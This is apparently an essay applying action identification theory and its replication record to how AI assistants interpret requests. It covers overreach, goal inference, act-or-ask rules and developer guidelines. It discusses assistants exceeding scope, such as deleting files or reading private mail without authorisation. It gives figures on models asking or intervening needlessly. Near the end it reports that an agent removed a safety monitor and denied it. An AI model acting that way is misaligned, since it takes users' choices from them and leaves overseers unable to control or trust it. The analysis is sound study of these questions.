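The measures of level do not help much in deciding. The low-level scale included the item "watched the red signal light", but only one group had a blinking light to watch. After the speech, the two groups whose instruction suited their audience were the most inclined to say that they had been "impressing the audience", and they had also made the fewest errors. People may describe an action in grander terms because it went well, which is a reason for caution about every study that asked people afterwards to describe what they had done.

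### Differences between people, and views of other people

Some people may think about most of their actions at a higher level than others do. In *Levels of Personal Agency*, Vallacher and Wegner (1989) used the Behavior Identification Form to study this as a dimension of personality. They called people who think of their actions in terms of motives and larger meanings "high-level agents", and people who think of details and means "low-level agents". They examined how a person's level relates to general competence, to whether the person plans or acts on impulse, and to how far the person's actions reflect their self-concept.

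A total score of this kind averages over actions that people treat very differently, so knowing that someone is a high-level agent would be a poor guide to how they think about a particular action, such as caring for houseplants. Among the students whom Sánchez and colleagues asked to think about the next day, 78 percent described picking an apple as "getting something to eat", but only 17 percent described caring for houseplants as "making the room look nice".

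The level at which people identify someone else's actions depends partly on how they feel about that person. *What Do I Think You're Doing?* (Kozak, Marsh and Wegner, 2006) reports five studies that asked participants about a target person's actions and mind. Participants who identified the actions at a higher level also credited the target with more intention and thought. They used higher-level identities for people they liked and lower-level ones for people who had suffered a misfortune. They identified a liked target's good actions at a higher level than the bad ones, and did the reverse for a disliked target. Telling participants to take the target's point of view raised the level of identification but did not change how much mind they attributed to the target.

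Liking and sympathy can thus change how an observer describes an action even when the action stays the same. The replication evidence is mixed. The entry *What do i think you're doing?* in FORRT's public database of replications lists one attempt, by Hin and Feldman in 2021. The original study found a correlation of .30 between higher identities and the attribution of mind, with a 90 percent interval from .02 to .53. The replication found .08, with an interval from −.07 to .24. The original estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a real correlation close to zero.

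### Distance and the replication record

Researchers have scrutinized construal level theory much more than action identification theory, partly because so many of them use it. The experiments that established an effect of distance on the Behavior Identification Form were small. Among the earlier experiments that Sánchez and colleagues list, the four that reported the largest effects had between 26 and 68 participants each. The one with the most participants, an unpublished study from 2009 with 897, found a small effect in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction.

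Sánchez and colleagues then ran a larger test of their own and registered the analysis plan in advance. Students spent a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year in the future, then filled in the form. After exclusions, 485 students remained. Those who imagined life a year away chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined life a day away. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.46.

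Calderon and colleagues tested 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They repeated published experiments on distance in time and space and designed two new ones modeled on them. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means people chose more abstract descriptions for the more distant case, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Close and distant versions | Original effect | New effect, with 95% interval |
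|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A flat near one's own city or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Other people | Actions of a similar or a dissimilar person | No single original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A friend's move that is 95% or 5% likely | No single original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, adding on average about a third of an abstract choice out of 19. A new experiment would need nearly 5,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting this effect, while the median study in this literature had 70.

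The result for other people contradicts the theory, but the wording of the questionnaire explains it. Participants chose flattering descriptions for someone who resembled them, and those descriptions were usually the abstract ones. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how positive each option sounded, the effect disappeared. The same preference for flattering descriptions may have contributed to the finding by Kozak and colleagues that people identify the good actions of those they like at a higher level. The effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12, after the adjustment for wording.

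The journal that published Calderon and colleagues' replication in April 2026 has also published criticism of it. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that many participants were inattentive or weren't reading in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. It also presents a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study, and both show an effect of time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories* also raises questions about design and measurement, but argues that researchers should revise theories as evidence accumulates rather than declare them successes or failures.

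Inattention does not seem to explain much. About one in five participants in the experiment on time failed a question about what they had been asked to imagine, and excluding them left the estimate at 0.08, although the interval then included zero. The objection that the manipulations were weak is harder to dismiss. Students in the study by Sánchez and colleagues spent a minute thinking about a particular day, whereas Calderon and colleagues mainly put the words "tomorrow" or "next year" into the questions. Yet in the multi-laboratory data, laboratories where the manipulation felt stronger did not find larger effects. The intervals from the two projects overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, so both are consistent with a small effect of time.

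Other replications cover more of the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly selected construal level studies with two and a half times the original sample sizes. According to the abstract, 19 failed to replicate. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports four large studies of whether people judge distant acts more severely or more generously than close ones. The studies found no systematic effect of distance in time, but they did find an effect of social distance, consistent with the original work.

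None of these projects tested the effect of difficulty, so their failures don't directly count against Vallacher and Wegner. Despite these failures, the questionnaire seems able to register a change of level. In earlier pretests by members of the same group, participants directly told to think more abstractly and those told to think more concretely differed on it by 1.42 standard deviations.

The experiments on coffee, Cheetos and speeches appear to have had no replication on a comparable scale, and they share some features with the distance studies whose effects shrank. The check on the two coffee cups and the original experiment on distance in time each used 32 people and found a difference of about one standard deviation. A heavy, unwieldy cup is a much stronger intervention than the word "tomorrow", so its effect may well survive a larger test. The effect on music volume is less certain,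 because it depends on a chain of several steps and was measured in groups as small as eight.

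## What carries over to an assistant: error, overreach and predictability

Action identification theory describes one person who has a purpose, carries out the act and notices whether it worked. When a user delegates a task to an assistant, the two split these roles, and either may notice a failure first. Any conclusion about assistants is therefore an inference from the theory, not one of its findings.

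### From one's own acts to acts for someone else

Some of the theory carries over almost unchanged because it doesn't depend on human psychology. The "by" order is the same whether a person or an assistant moves the meeting. The description also determines when the act is complete, as it did for the visitor at the door. An assistant working from "change the date" has finished once the entry shows Thursday, but one working from "have the meeting on Thursday at a time that suits both" still has to find out whether Dana can come.

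The flexibility of high-level control carries over too, but it becomes riskier because it can lead to overreach. The cyclist with the broken chain can go jogging instead without asking anyone. An assistant that swaps one means for another may use up the user's time or a supplier's goodwill without the user's agreement.

The analogy is weakest on what makes people change level. People settle at about the highest level they can manage, so a user's level depends on what the user finds difficult, and different things are difficult for an assistant. Moving one meeting in a repeating series without disturbing the others may take all of a user's attention for several minutes, while the assistant needs a single command. If the assistant settled on a level the way people do, it would settle higher than the user, planning the afternoon while the user was still worrying about which entries would change.

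This inference depends on an uncertain assumption. Experiments on students with coffee cups give no reason to think that an AI system has a prepotent identity, or that easy tasks raise its level. But designers could unintentionally produce the same effect, for example by rewarding an assistant for any broader help it gives. The mismatch can also run the other way, as when a user is thinking about the figures Dana will bring and the assistant is stuck on a login page.

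People who can't keep an action going tend to shift their attention down to its details. An assistant whose calendar edit fails could likewise check the date format. It could also pursue the same purpose another way, such as by writing to Dana from the user's account. The theory doesn't predict which of these software will do. Designers have to decide, and their decision affects overreach because the second option may involve acts the user never authorised.

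An assistant also has to infer a purpose that the user usually knows already. Human observers are not an ideal model for this. *What Do I Think You're Doing?* found that their feelings about a person can affect how they describe that person's actions.

Two further inferences concern the user:

- Handing over a task removes its difficulty, so the user should move up to the purpose, and then back down to the details if something goes wrong. Someone who said "sort out Thursday" in the morning may want to know by noon exactly who received which message. An assistant that works from a high-level description therefore still needs a low-level record of what it did.
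- If someone absorbed in the details of a date field answers yes to "Are you trying to clear your afternoon?", the question itself may have supplied the purpose, though the evidence for such effects is thin.

### A simple model of the loss

The trade-off between levels is easier to see with numbers. Let *k* be the level of the description from which the assistant acts. In the calendar example, level 0 is "edit the calendar entry", level 1 is "have the meeting on Thursday at a time that suits both" and level 2 is "free this afternoon to finish a report". The expected loss at level *k* is:

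L(k) = P(error) · C_error + E(out-of-scope acts) · C_over + P(surprise) · C_surprise

P(error) is the probability of a wording error or an inference error. E(out-of-scope acts) is the average number of acts per request that fall outside the request's scope. P(surprise) is the probability that the user would not have predicted what the assistant did. Each C can be thought of as the minutes the user spends putting things right.

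As *k* rises, the assistant relies less on the user's exact words and more on a guess about why the user spoke, so wording errors become rarer and inference errors become more common. The set of permitted means also grows, which gives the assistant more ways to exceed the scope of the request and to surprise the user. The figures below are invented and use penalties of 10 for an error, 20 for an out-of-scope act and 5 for a surprise.

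| | Level 0: edit the entry | Level 1: Thursday, at a time that suits both | Level 2: free the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wording error | .20 | .05 | .01 |
| Probability of an inference error | 0 | .04 | .27 |
| P(error), the sum of the two | .20 | .09 | .28 |
| Out-of-scope acts per request | 0 | .02 | .30 |
| P(surprise) | .05 | .10 | .45 |
| **Expected loss** | **2.25** | **1.80** | **11.05** |

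Level 1 performs best, but its margin over level 0 is small: it gains 1.10 from fewer errors and loses 0.65 to overreach and surprise. The two levels would tie if inference errors at level 1 rose from 4 percent to 8.5 percent, so the best level depends partly on how well the assistant can infer what people want.

Better inference would not fix level 2, because the assistant's loss there would be 8.35 even if it never mistook the user's purpose. Most of that loss would come from acts like cancelling the supplier call without permission.

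The formula treats all out-of-scope acts as equally harmful, although declining one invitation is much less serious than deleting the only copy of a file. It can also count one act three times, since cancelling the supplier call may be an error, an overreach and a surprise. That is reasonable only if each term covers a separate harm, with C_surprise covering just the harm of being caught unprepared. Telling the user immediately that the meeting is at 8.30 on Thursday reduces C_surprise, because the user can still attend, but it doesn't make the choice of 8.30 easier to predict.

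### When the middle level loses

A middle level is best only if moving up to it lowers total expected loss and moving up again raises it. Changing one figure in the example can make either condition false.

Suppose the penalty for an out-of-scope act is 100 instead of 20, perhaps because the assistant can delete files or send payments. The loss at level 1 rises to 3.40 while the loss at level 0 stays at 2.25, so level 0 is now the better choice. This is true for any penalty above 42.5, a little over four times the penalty for an error.

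Level 0 also has the lower loss for a user who chooses words precisely. If such a user has already checked Dana's working hours, P(error) at level 0 might be .02, which reduces the loss to 0.45. Level 1 would have a higher loss even if it never produced an error, because its overreach and surprise alone add up to 0.90.

The highest level can also have the lowest loss. Suppose the user says, "I need this afternoon for the report. Rearrange anything you like." The user has stated the purpose, so the assistant has little left to infer. The user has also widened the scope to include the supplier call. With an error rate of .01, no out-of-scope acts and a surprise rate of .20, level 2 has a loss of only 1.10.

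An assistant that infers an intermediate goal can do worse than one that follows the literal request or one that infers the user's deeper goal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to forward a spreadsheet to an auditor. If the assistant follows the literal request, it forwards the file. If it takes the goal to be "give the auditor something readable", it sends a PDF, which removes the formulas. If it takes the goal to be "let the auditor check the calculations", it sends the original spreadsheet.

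The best level of abstraction for an assistant can therefore change from one request to the next, and even between two steps of the same request if one is easy to undo and the other is not.

### Inferring the purpose

The model takes the probability of an inference error as given. Bayesian goal inference estimates how likely each of a user's possible purposes is. The assistant starts with a probability for each purpose, works out how likely the user's words and actions would be if the user had that purpose, and updates the probabilities accordingly.

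Suppose the user is moving Dana's meeting either to clear the afternoon or to wait for figures that arrive on Wednesday, and the assistant considers these equally likely. Someone clearing the afternoon could have named any of several days, so the chance of their saying "Thursday" might be 25 percent. Someone waiting for the figures would probably choose Thursday, say with a chance of 75 percent. After hearing "Thursday", the assistant should put the probability that the user is clearing the afternoon at 25 percent. If it then sees the user open the report, which is four times as likely if the user is clearing the afternoon, that probability rises to 57 percent.

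Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that works in this way in simulated worlds. It goes through four steps:

1. It lists every goal the person might have and gives each the same probability.
2. For each goal, it works out a plan for the person and the assistant together.
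3. It raises the probability of goals whose plans fit the person's movements and words. A language model estimates how likely someone with a given plan would be to give that instruction.
4. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals according to their probabilities.

In one of the worlds, a person tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when the gem they want is behind two red doors, and CLIPS fetches two keys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with an assistant that followed the instruction literally by the most efficient route. Over 30 such problems, 97 percent of the help CLIPS chose was right, against 65 percent for the literal assistant, whose plans took 1.55 times as long. CLIPS inferred goals best when it used both the person's words and their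 movements, giving the true goal an average probability of .74, compared with .55 using only the words and .31 using only the movements.

These results are good evidence that purposes help an assistant resolve ambiguous words. They are weaker evidence about scope, because the objective that CLIPS minimises has no penalty for acting beyond the request. Fetching a second key is harmless in a puzzle with one person and a few doors, but the equivalent for an assistant managing a calendar might be scheduling a second meeting that nobody asked for.

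CLIPS also chooses from a complete list of goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method breaks down when the list gets too long. Nobody could list all the reasons for moving a meeting. Molinaro and colleagues add that the evidence, such as old messages and documents, is mostly about the past, while goals concern the future. An assistant could explain everything a user did last week and still be wrong about what they want today.

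CLIPS does not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person. Otherwise, an assistant that had done nothing so far could conclude that the user must want something that requires no help. This safeguard matters outside puzzles too, since an assistant that has left the supplier call alone all morning should not take its own inaction as a sign that the user wants to keep the call.

### Acting, asking or waiting

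An assistant with a probability for each purpose still has to decide what to do. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described an early method for doing this, also in a calendar assistant, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). The program, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then waited, asked the user or drafted an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility.

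If *p* is the probability that the user wants the act, the expected utility of acting is *p* times the value of acting when they want it, plus (1 − *p*) times the value of acting when they don't. The expected utilities of asking and waiting have the same form. The table applies the rule to the supplier call, with invented values on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | User wants the call moved | User does not want it moved |
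|---|---|---|
| Leave the call alone | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ask | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Move the call | 1.00 | 0 |

With these values, the assistant should leave the call alone when *p* is below 33 percent, ask when *p* is between 33 and 89 percent, and move the call when *p* is higher. Suppose the user wants the call moved only if the purpose is to clear the afternoon. After hearing "Thursday", the assistant puts the probability of that purpose at 25 percent, so it should say nothing. After seeing the user open the report, it puts the probability at 57 percent, so it should ask.

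The thresholds depend on the situation. In Horvitz's account, an unwanted act does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the assistant should be surer before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the assistant can act on weaker evidence. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves.

The loss model compares levels over many requests and assumes that the assistant will act, while Horvitz's rule is for deciding whether to take a single action and includes the option of asking the user. Neither separates scope from preference unless someone builds that distinction into the values. At a probability of 90 percent, the assistant in the table would move the supplier call without permission. If the user wants to be consulted even about changes they would welcome, the value of moving the call without asking might be 0.88 instead of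 1. Asking would then be better than moving the call at every probability, so the assistant would never move it without asking.

Horvitz also recommended that an assistant do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. For Dana's meeting, an assistant could similarly mark two possible hours on Thursday and wait to send an invitation.

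Researchers still use this approach. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) traces the idea of choosing between acting and asking by expected utility to a 2000 paper by Paek and Horvitz. Recent versions calculate the value of information, which is how much better the assistant could expect to do if it had the answer. In the supplier example at 57 percent, the best option without asking is to leave the call alone, with an expected utility of 0.77. With the answer, the assistant could always do the right thing and score 1, so the answer is worth 0.23. The interruption would lower utility by about 0.12, so the assistant should ask. At 25 percent, the answer is worth 0.10 and the interruption would lower utility by 0.14, so it should not ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a rule of this kind on tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking. It matched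 or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) combines this calculation with goal inference. A language model proposes possible intentions in ordinary words, so the assistant doesn't need a complete list, and the assistant asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. In a test on household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Language models simulated the users, so the burden of interruptions was an assumption.

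Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the simulated users correct the assistant after it acted. The assistant then often calculated that asking a question was no better than acting first and accepting a correction. Acting first suits a draft that only the user sees, but it suits Dana's meeting less well, because correcting an invitation that has already gone out takes up Dana's time too.

### Four policies

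A **literal** policy follows the wording of the request. It works best for precise users and for acts that are hard to undo, as in the cases where level 0 did best. Users can also learn to predict it. But most requests leave something open, so there is often no purely literal way to carry them out. Even keeping Dana's meeting at three is a guess. The policy also takes its level of abstraction from the user's wording. "Sort out my afternoon" is a high-level request, and a literal reading of it lets the assistant do a great deal.

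Assistants that take instructions literally also shift work onto the user. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. They gave colleagues the general aim and left them room to explore. For the AI they wrote exhaustive, step-by-step instructions, because they expected it to follow the wording and miss the purpose. The participants didn't run the instructions, so the study shows what they expected of AI systems but not whether the extra detail helped.

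A **purpose-led** policy works from the highest-level purpose the assistant can infer. It does well when the user has stated the purpose and doesn't mind how the assistant achieves it, and the success of CLIPS shows how much a purpose can help when extra acts are harmless. The main objection is overreach, which better inference doesn't prevent. The policy also sets no limit on how high-level the inferred purpose can be. Above the free afternoon is "do well at work", and above that are aims that would justify almost anything. When people find a task difficult, their attention returns to the details of what they are doing, but an assistant that handles the details easily may have no comparable check unless its designers add one.

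Under a **matching** policy, the assistant works at the level at which the user is currently thinking. Jung and colleagues propose something close to this, advising designers to fit the scope and abstraction of an agent's interventions to what the user is doing. This makes most sense for what an assistant says while someone is working. For example, a remark about the time zone is useful to someone filling in an invitation. Matching also makes the assistant less likely to lead someone absorbed in details to adopt a purpose it suggested.

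Matching the user's level of abstraction is harder to defend as a rule for what the assistant does. The assistant can't see the user's level, and the user's wording is poor evidence of it. Petridis and colleagues' participants had broad aims but gave the AI narrow instructions, so an assistant that matched the instructions would have misjudged them. Even a correct reading can mislead, because the user's level shows what they need to attend to when they do the task themselves, and they may want to stop attending to it. People often think about details because the task is hard, and someone who has spent ten minutes fighting with a repeating calendar entry may want the assistant to handle the details.

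Under a **layered** policy, the assistant represents what the user wants at several levels of abstraction but acts at the lowest one that suffices. It uses the higher levels to choose among permitted means, to decide whether to ask, and to warn the user. Molinaro and colleagues similarly want systems to keep every relevant level as context while focusing on the immediate target.

In the calendar example, changing only the date isn't enough, because Dana never works on Thursday afternoons. The assistant moves up to the description "Thursday, at a time that suits both" and finds that nine and eleven are free. If the user may be waiting for Dana's figures, the assistant can use that higher description to choose between the two permitted hours, and eleven is better because it leaves time to read them. If the figures are meant for the report due on Wednesday, a Thursday meeting would be too late,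 so the assistant has a reason to warn the user before changing anything.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful definition of "suffices". An assistant should act if some action is acceptable under every preference or objective the user might have, and ask only if each possibility can be met but no single action meets them all. If eleven on Thursday works both for someone clearing the afternoon and for someone waiting for figures, the assistant doesn't need to know which purpose the user has. If no hour on Thursday suits both people, knowing more about the user's purpose won't help, and the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change, such as Friday morning. The definition is strict, because a single far-fetched possibility can force a question, whereas Horvitz's rule would give that possibility little weight.

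In the loss model, layering brings a modest gain. Suppose the higher descriptions reduce errors at level 1 from 9 percent to 6 percent, and the assistant asks one question in every ten requests, with each question adding 1 to the loss. The loss falls from 1.80 to 1.60. The gain would disappear if, once in every hundred requests, the assistant looked through private mail without authorisation to find out why the user wants Thursday. Layering can also make the assistant harder to predict.

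The policy also requires an assistant to recognise when it already has enough information, which is difficult for current models. Li and colleagues gave several models 4,320 problems, including meeting scheduling, and half of the problems needed no question or change to the request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 14 percent of that half wrong, usually by intervening when it could have acted, but under 1 percent of the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 22 percent and 4 percent wrong, respectively. The prompts caused some of the errors. On a separate set of paired problems, Astra judged both problems in a pair correctly 77 percent of the time, which rose to 98 percent when the prompt specified what each kind of answer had to contain.

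## How developers' rules and existing systems read a request

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave, including how to interpret a request. Both companies want something close to the layered policy, under which an assistant keeps track of several levels of the user's aims but acts at the lowest one that suffices.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to the goals behind them and to standards the person hasn't mentioned. Claude should also respect people's right to make their own decisions and care about their wellbeing, including in the long term.

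A draft that became public in late 2025 named three of these layers and gave examples:

- Immediate desires are what the person wants from this exchange. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one is too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want different content, so rewriting the argument is too liberal.
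- Final goals are the reasons behind the request. A person who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work. Claude should therefore point out other bugs it notices, but need not fix them.
- Background desiderata are standards the person might never think to list, such as staying in the programming language they already use.

In the bug example, as with the supplier call, the higher-level description affects what the assistant tells the user more than what it changes.

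Background desiderata, such as keeping the invitation polite, apply at every level of the ladder of "how" and "why" rather than belonging to one of them. Politeness is neither a way to move a meeting nor a reason for moving it. An assistant could therefore identify the user's purpose exactly and still annoy them by sending Dana a curt note.

Concern for wellbeing could lead an assistant to interpret a request very abstractly, since almost anything might be good for someone in the long run. Respect for autonomy limits this. In the draft, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to fix it the user's way.

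The constitution's standards for a good professional also include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do. Anthropic wants Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Waiting for an answer can waste hours on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, for example by making its choices clear and easy to reverse.

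### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and defines it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

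In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rejects using "what matters to them" to justify working from a very high-level description of what the user wants. It says that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

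This restriction applies even if the model is right that the user will regret the email, because the choice still belongs to the user. OpenAI thus treats overreach as a separate problem from inference error.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system rules from OpenAI, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version.

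The ranking also determines when an inferred wish is enough to change a default. Context can override a guideline, as when a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as truthfulness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults are a basis for trust, so any departure from them should be visible. In the October version, a user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't infer that the user wants this merely because they seem likely to enjoy it.

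A new section covers memories, earlier conversations, files and the results of tools. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, picks out several of its rules:

- Preferences that a model infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority.
- A request made in one situation is not a standing preference unless the user says so.
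- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded.
- The model should not use or mention information merely because it is available.

Suppose an assistant remembers that the user moved the last few meetings to mornings. If the user now says "Thursday at three", the assistant should book three o'clock. If the user names only the day, the memory may help it choose an hour, though a few past choices don't establish a rule.

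OpenAI also restricts what a model reveals to other people. In one of its examples, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Likewise, an assistant that knows the user is behind on a report can use that fact to choose an hour, but should leave it out of its note to Dana.

**Underspecified tasks with side effects.** In one example from the 2025 Spec, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. The assistant doesn't have to resolve every uncertainty. Sorting the files into a folder would fit many readings of "clean up", but deleting them would fit only a few.

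In March 2026, OpenAI said a model should control side effects by minimising irreversible actions, keeping its actions proportionate to the objective, avoiding bad surprises and favouring approaches it can undo. It should balance these against finishing the task quickly and well. Under the expanded guidance in the October revision, the model should state its assumption or ask when a situation is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. Cornelißen describes OpenAI's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one with changed bank details.

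OpenAI also changed its rule on controlling side effects from a root rule to a user-level default, so users can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference. Making the rule waivable fits the idea that scope depends on what the user authorises, since someone who says "Rearrange anything you like" has accepted side effects that another user would object to. But under a related rule that OpenAI made root-level, a model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

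### Where the two documents agree and differ

Both companies want the model to understand why the user is asking, and to use that understanding mainly to fill in details and raise points the user may have missed. Neither gives the model general permission to pursue a purpose it has guessed, even if the guess is good.

OpenAI's Spec and Anthropic's constitution differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as centred on character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the contrast. OpenAI has a rule to settle conflicts between an inferred preference and an explicit instruction. Anthropic mostly gives Claude considerations to balance and explains the reasons for them, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

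A rule is easier to check from outside. Someone reading a session record can see whether the model followed an inferred preference over an instruction, but would find it harder to judge whether it balanced autonomy against wellbeing correctly. But rules still need interpretation. In "Move my 3pm with Dana to Thursday", the user mentions three o'clock to identify the meeting, and may or may not also want the new meeting at three. OpenAI's rule protects explicit instructions, but the assistant still has to work out whether the hour is part of one.

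Anthropic asks Claude to care directly about the user's long-term good, while OpenAI puts more weight on helping people reflect and choose. Under either approach, a model would probably question the angry email, then send it if the user insisted. The model's behavior might differ when the user hasn't raised the subject. For example, if a user books calls until midnight every day, Anthropic's wording seems to give a model more reason to comment.

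OpenAI explicitly limits how abstract a goal its models should act on. The Spec opens with the company's own aims, including benefiting humanity, but OpenAI explains that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

Both documents leave much to judgement. In terms of the earlier loss model, the companies name the harms but don't assign the penalties. They don't specify how likely a misunderstanding has to be before the assistant should ask a question, or how an hour of delay compares with an unwelcome change to the calendar. General figures would be hard to give because the answers depend on the user and the task. Examples could help more, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The case of the changed bank details is arguably an obvious one, since any careful clerk would check. Moving the supplier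 call is harder to judge, because the user might welcome it and the damage would be small.

These documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but models don't always behave accordingly. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It says its models fall short because training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model may also learn to do the right thing for an unintended reason, and then act differently in a new situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Readers can classify that as a failure using the Spec, but they would need other evidence to estimate how common such failures are.

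### Gabriel's ladder from instructions to values

Philosophers had distinguished similar layers before either company published these documents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel asked what it would mean for an AI system to do what people want and separated six possible targets. The right-hand column applies them to Dana's meeting.

| What the system follows | What it might do |
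|---|---|
| Instructions | Change the date of the entry to Thursday |
| Expressed intentions | Find an hour on Thursday when Dana can come |
| Revealed preferences | Choose the morning, because the user often cancels afternoon meetings |
| Informed preferences | Choose Friday, because the user would have said Friday if they had known that Dana's figures will be late |
| Interests or wellbeing | Keep Thursday free, because the user needs a rest |
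| Values | Leave the meeting on Tuesday, because the user promised Dana an answer that day |

Gabriel found problems with each target. Following instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted, as when everything King Midas touched turned to gold. People can intend foolish or harmful things, and their behaviour reflects bad habits as well as preferences. If a system follows values, someone has to decide whose. Gabriel concluded that the main task is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements.

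This ladder differs from the one that runs from "how" to "why". Each of Gabriel's targets relies on a different authority, such as the user's words, their past behaviour or what is good for them, and each can be described at a high or low level. An instruction can be very abstract, such as "Get my week under control", and a preference revealed only through behaviour can be very specific, such as one for meetings that start on the hour.

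An assistant can therefore act on a user's higher-level purpose without substituting its own view of their interests. If the user says they want a free afternoon for the report, the assistant can work from that purpose while still relying on the user's own words. If it keeps Thursday free because the user looks tired, it is relying on its own view of their interests. OpenAI's rule that explicit instructions override inferred preferences limits this kind of substitution. OpenAI's guidance on side effects also restrains an assistant that might use drastic means to pursue a correct and clearly stated purpose.

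Both companies make some use of informed preferences, the fourth row of the table. OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, but it wants them to share that information and let the user decide. In the example of the late figures, the assistant would tell the user about the delay and suggest Friday rather than booking it.

### What 198 research systems assume about intent

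Every interactive system also has assumptions about users built into its design, even if its developer has published no rules. Ram and colleagues compared these assumptions in systems from 198 papers published between January 2016 and August 2026. They selected most of the papers from 1,352 records in eleven human-computer interaction venues. All the systems support open-ended work such as writing, coding or design, so the findings apply only by analogy to a typical calendar assistant.

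The papers describe software, and readers can't tell from them what users had in mind, so Ram and colleagues recorded what each system takes the user to want. Two researchers independently classified a quarter of the papers, resolved their disagreements, and then split the rest.

**Grain** is their term for the level at which the system takes up an intent. It has three values, adapted from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's account of intention:

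- *Distal* intents are end states. Users of agentAR, for example, describe an augmented reality application that they want, and the system plans and builds it.
- *Proximal* intents are concrete operations. In Scones, a user tells the system how to change the current sketch.
- *Motor* intents are physical actions. SonifyAR takes the events that a user physically triggers in augmented reality as the basis for its sound effects.

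Most of the systems handle intents at more than one level, usually distal and proximal together, and motor intents are rare. In the review's strongest pattern, the user describes a result and the system translates it into settings, a structure or constraints that software can carry out. These systems move from "why" to "how". The request about Dana's meeting presents the reverse problem, because the user has named an operation and the assistant has to work out its purpose. Success at translating outcomes into steps is therefore little evidence that an assistant can infer a purpose from a step.

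Ram and colleagues also point out that this kind of translation assumes the user already has an outcome in mind. Someone starting a design often doesn't. A system that efficiently turns their first sentence into a finished product may commit them to something they were only trying out.

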